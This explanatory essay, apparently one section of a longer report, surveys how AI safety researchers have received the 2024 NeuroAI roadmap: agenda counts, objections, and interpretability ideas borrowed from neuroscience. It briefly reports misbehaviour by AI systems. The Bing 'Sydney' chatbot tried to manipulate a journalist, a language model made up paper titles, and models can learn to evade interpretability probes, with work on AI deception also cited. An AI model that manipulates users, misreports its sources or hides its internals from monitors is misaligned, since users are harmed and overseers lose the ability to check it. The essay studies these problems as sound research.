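Few AI safety researchers outside neuroscience appear to have responded publicly to the 2024 roadmap. Many of them use methods descended from neuroscience to interpret AI systems, but they did so before the roadmap appeared. They have taken up almost none of the proposals that need brain recordings. The objections they and others raise apply to the whole programme: neuroscience may be too slow, it may advance AI capabilities faster than safety, and the useful properties of brains may not carry over to language models.

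### Where brain research appears in AI safety

Mineault and colleagues released the first version of the roadmap on 27 November 2024 and a revision on 3 April 2025. They posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and invited researchers, engineers, policymakers and funders to contact them. Jan Leike, who now works on safety at Anthropic, reviewed a draft, though this doesn't imply that he agrees with it.

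The best overview of the wider field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), part of a yearly survey by the research consultancy Arb Research. Its team processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, and sorted about 800 links into research agendas. Two of the agendas concern the brain directly. "Brainlike-AGI Safety" is essentially Byrnes's programme, and "Human inductive biases" aims to find out how people learn trust, honesty and willingness to accept correction, so that AI systems might learn them too. Neither agenda's description mentions neural recordings, digital twins or wiring maps.

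| Agenda in the 2025 survey | Connection to brain research | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Splits a network's activity into readable features, using a method descended from a model of V1 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | Traces the circuits inside a network | 33 |
| Activation engineering | Changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity | 15 |
| Model psychopathology | Studies strange failures, as neurologists study patients with brain damage | 9 |
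| Brainlike-AGI Safety | Looks for the brain circuits behind social instincts | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | Studies how people learn | 6 |

The two agendas about the brain account for 12 of about 800 links, or about 1.5%. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" (adjusting a model's behaviour through further training). Most of them work at AI companies, and they would have to adopt brain data if it proved useful.

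These counts are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, and the same work can appear under several. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the titles listed for its work seemed to be made up by a language model, although the links were correct. The list now has the real titles. With a few exceptions, the survey covers work from 30 November 2024 onwards, and the roadmap's first version came out three days earlier.

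Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper is "not strong negative evidence" about its relevance. It also found that technical critiques are fairly rare in AI safety, even for agendas with far more staff. The lack of published critiques of the roadmap is therefore normal and doesn't suggest approval or contempt.

Brain research also seems to have received little attention at a December 2025 workshop in San Diego, where FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, brought together more than 300 researchers. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) summarises the talks as covering safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), ways to control untrusted models, cybersecurity, interpretability, benchmarks and governance. It does not list brain research, though a short summary could easily leave out a single talk.

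OpenAI has safety teams for interpretability and robustness, two of the roadmap's main concerns, but none of the teams that Arb Research names is devoted to brain research. Plans for such research could appear in a public alignment agenda, but Arb Research found no such agenda from OpenAI. Researchers at other companies have run individual studies that fit the roadmap. Several of the people who tuned vision networks on human odd-one-out choices worked at Google DeepMind, and that study came out before the roadmap. Anthropic's researchers looked for a global workspace in Claude.

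The clearest citation of the roadmap from the safety community is *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum for a short talk. It asks whether brain-inspired AI will bring the safety gains that Mineault and colleagues suggest, or whether many people will instead use their own brain signals to shape AI systems, leaving regulators with many more systems to oversee. The roadmap does not cover governance questions like this one.

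NeuroAI had some support before the roadmap existed. A reader who commented on *What's the problem & Why work on it now*, the first post in Byrnes's series, argued that nobody should see NeuroAI as "quaint or irrelevant to AI safety". The commenter cited deep correspondences that researchers had found between AI programs and brain regions since 2014. This argument is weaker than it seemed, because networks with different goals can match the same brain recordings equally well. The commenter also wanted neuroscientists to take AI safety seriously, and the roadmap was partly an answer to that.

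### Byrnes's qualified support

Byrnes is the safety researcher outside academic neuroscience who has engaged most with these ideas, and he supports some of them much more than others. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists his April 2023 post "Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective", where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival. It also lists a November 2023 post that gives eight examples to explain his "pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering". He therefore favours mapping the brain's wiring but doubts that researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it works.

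Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brain maps would let people emulate a mind they couldn't explain, whereas Byrnes wants the maps to explain one part of the mind, the innate circuits that supply its rewards. If he is right, a partial map covering the hypothalamus and brainstem in several species would be more useful for safety than a complete map of the cortex.

In "Against empathy-by-default" (October 2024), Steven Byrnes disagrees with people who expect kindness to emerge from brain-like learning by itself. In his theory, an AI system that copied the cortex's learning method but not the brain's social drives would be intelligent but indifferent to people. Most of the large brain models now being built are models of the cortex.

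These posts all predate the roadmap, so they are not evaluations of it. Byrnes is also not fully independent, since he collaborates with Marblestone, one of the roadmap's authors.

### The speed of neuroscience

The most common objection is that neuroscience moves too slowly to affect AI while it still matters. Mineault and colleagues accept this as a fair criticism of the field's past, as does Marblestone. In Asterisk, he recalls that optimism about brain-inspired AI perhaps peaked with DeepMind's Atari program in 2013. By about 2020, many AI researchers had accepted Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat carefully designed ones, including those based on the brain. Marblestone adds that knowledge of neuroscience is still "primitive".

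The disagreement is therefore about what neuroscience will be able to do. Mineault and colleagues argue that a decade of investment, much of it from the US BRAIN Initiative, has changed what neuroscientists can do. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, adds that new kinds of organisation, such as E11 Bio, are removing specific obstacles that ordinary laboratories could not remove.

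These are good reasons to expect neuroscience to speed up, but the objection is about its speed relative to AI. The roadmap's seven-year programme, counted from publication, would end in late 2031. Stanford's project to model human brains would finish five years of recording around then, and researchers would still have to turn the data into something an AI company could use. AI is helping neuroscience catch up, as PATHFINDER's effect on proofreading shows, but AI companies also use AI to speed up their own work.

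Mineault and colleagues also cite the benefits to neuroscience and medicine as a fallback justification, which they call a "default good" scenario. Those benefits address the objection that the money would be wasted, but they don't make the research any more likely to improve AI safety in time.

Schons, who led the 2025 emulation report, has become less sure of the AI safety argument for emulation. In Asimov Press, he now presents emulation mainly as a tool for discovery that would let scientists run some experiments digitally before trying them on living brains.

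The objection applies least to work that needs no new recordings. Researchers can test interpretability methods on AI systems today, and Byrnes's theory of social instincts depends mostly on existing literature. In a July 2024 post titled "AGI safety warrants planning ahead", Byrnes also argued for starting early, replying to Dileep George, an AI researcher who also takes ideas from the brain.

### Capability gains

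Another objection is that whatever explains how brains work so well will also help companies build more powerful AI. Byrnes gives this some support in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, where he argues that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain as a whole. If he is right, researchers would learn how to build brain-like AI first and might not learn how to make it safe until much later.

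The objection that neuroscience could make AI dangerous conflicts with the objection that it is too slow to affect AI at all. They can both be true only if advancing AI capabilities requires less neuroscience than making AI safe, as Byrnes's argument implies.

Mineault and colleagues reply that they chose approaches with at least a chance of improving safety without greatly increasing capability. In a November 2024 talk in Bangkok, Mineault argued that NeuroAI could help create the technologies sought by "d/acc", a movement to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. That is plausible for a vision system that resists adversarial images, but much harder to argue for a wiring map of the brain or a theory of how the cortex learns, since their effect depends on who uses them.

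The notice on the Effective Altruism Forum cites a 2026 paper by Short, Basart and Erisken that used EEG patterns to change how much attention a transformer paid to each part of its input. This is close to the roadmap's proposal to tune AI on brain data, but the benefit was better performance.

AE Studio takes the opposite view of capability gains. Safety researchers call the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe an "alignment tax". According to Arb Research, AE Studio looks for methods with a negative tax, which make a system both safer and more capable. Companies would adopt such methods without persuasion, but the roadmap's preference would count them as riskier choices. Which view is right depends on whether AI companies would have found the capability gains anyway. If they would, a safer route to the same gains does no harm.

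One agenda in Arb Research's survey addresses a separate concern, that today's interpretability tools rely on AI running as linear algebra on graphics processors. If developers switched to neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons compute, tools that read or steer a model's internal activity might stop working. The National Science Foundation's roadmap promotes brain-like hardware to save energy, so its success could undermine the safety methods that researchers use most.

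### Transfer to language models

The roadmap's best experimental results concern vision, but the most capable AI systems are built around language models. Nobody has shown that the robustness of an animal's visual system can help a language model resist a manipulative request. AI companies already defend their models, mainly with classifiers and monitors that check inputs and outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work on such safeguards, with funding from most of the big companies.

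Many safety researchers also think language models may already have learned what brain data would teach them. Arb Research describes one assumption behind iterative alignment as a "fundamentally humanish ontology", meaning that models trained on human text learn roughly the same concepts as people. If this is true, brain data has less to add about concepts that people write about, though it might still help with things they rarely put into words, such as how they avoid a collision.

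AI models can also learn the wrong properties from human text. The Transmitter's essay recalls that in 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney, told a journalist that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The essay suggests that the chatbot may have learned some of this behavior from hostile exchanges on the internet. Safety researchers worry about this more generally, and Arb Research lists "Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe" among its standard alignment problems.

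The essay responds, "We don't have to import brains wholesale," but acknowledges that many of the abilities most relevant to safety are poorly understood, including resisting adversarial examples, balancing competing rewards and simulating other minds. Engineers can't selectively copy an ability until someone has identified what produces it.

Some safety researchers want to avoid the problem by not building agents. MIT physicist Max Tegmark has called for more work on AI tools that don't act on their own, and Arb Research lists a similar agenda called "Scientist AI". Such tools would have less need for human-like caution or cooperation. The essay calls this precaution "laudable" but expects companies to build agents anyway because automation is profitable. Events have supported that prediction, but it is a reason to make agents safe by any method, not specifically by drawing on neuroscience.

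The transfer objection matters less to Byrnes, because he designs his rewards for a later kind of AI. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which announces the 2026 revision of his series, he argues that language models still have large gaps in planning and carrying out long tasks on their own. Such gaps can close quickly, as the gap on the ARC puzzles did.

### What safety researchers have borrowed

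Interpretability is the part of the programme that safety researchers have taken up on a large scale. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, and describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly".

Very little of this transfer can be due to the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, because it was already well advanced when they described it. Sparse coding and representation engineering are both older, and Anthropic demonstrated its Golden Gate Bridge feature in May 2024, six months before the roadmap came out. Anthropic's global workspace study came later, but its researchers worked from Baars's theory.

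Safety researchers have borrowed other ideas without using neural data. Arb Research compares the study of odd failures in language models to the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. One such failure is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that "B is A". AE Studio's method for reducing deception trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, an idea from research on empathy. Of the four works listed on "mild optimisation", which tries to stop AI systems from pursuing a goal without limit, three concern homeostasis.

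Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote all three. His work is close to the roadmap's suggestion that rewards should shrink as needs are met, but he used small simulated worlds and tests of language models. Ideas like this are easy to adopt because an engineer can write a homeostatic reward in a few lines of code. Brain recordings are expensive, and so far no experiment has given a safety team at an AI company a strong reason to pay for them.

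The borrowed interpretability methods also have problems. In July 2026, FAR.AI held another workshop, in Seoul, for nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes interpretations that assume the wrong structure and probes that a model learns to evade. Neuroscientists know the first problem well from the microprocessor test. They have less experience with the second, because neurons don't change their activity to evade an electrode, but training can reward a network for hiding what a probe is meant to detect.
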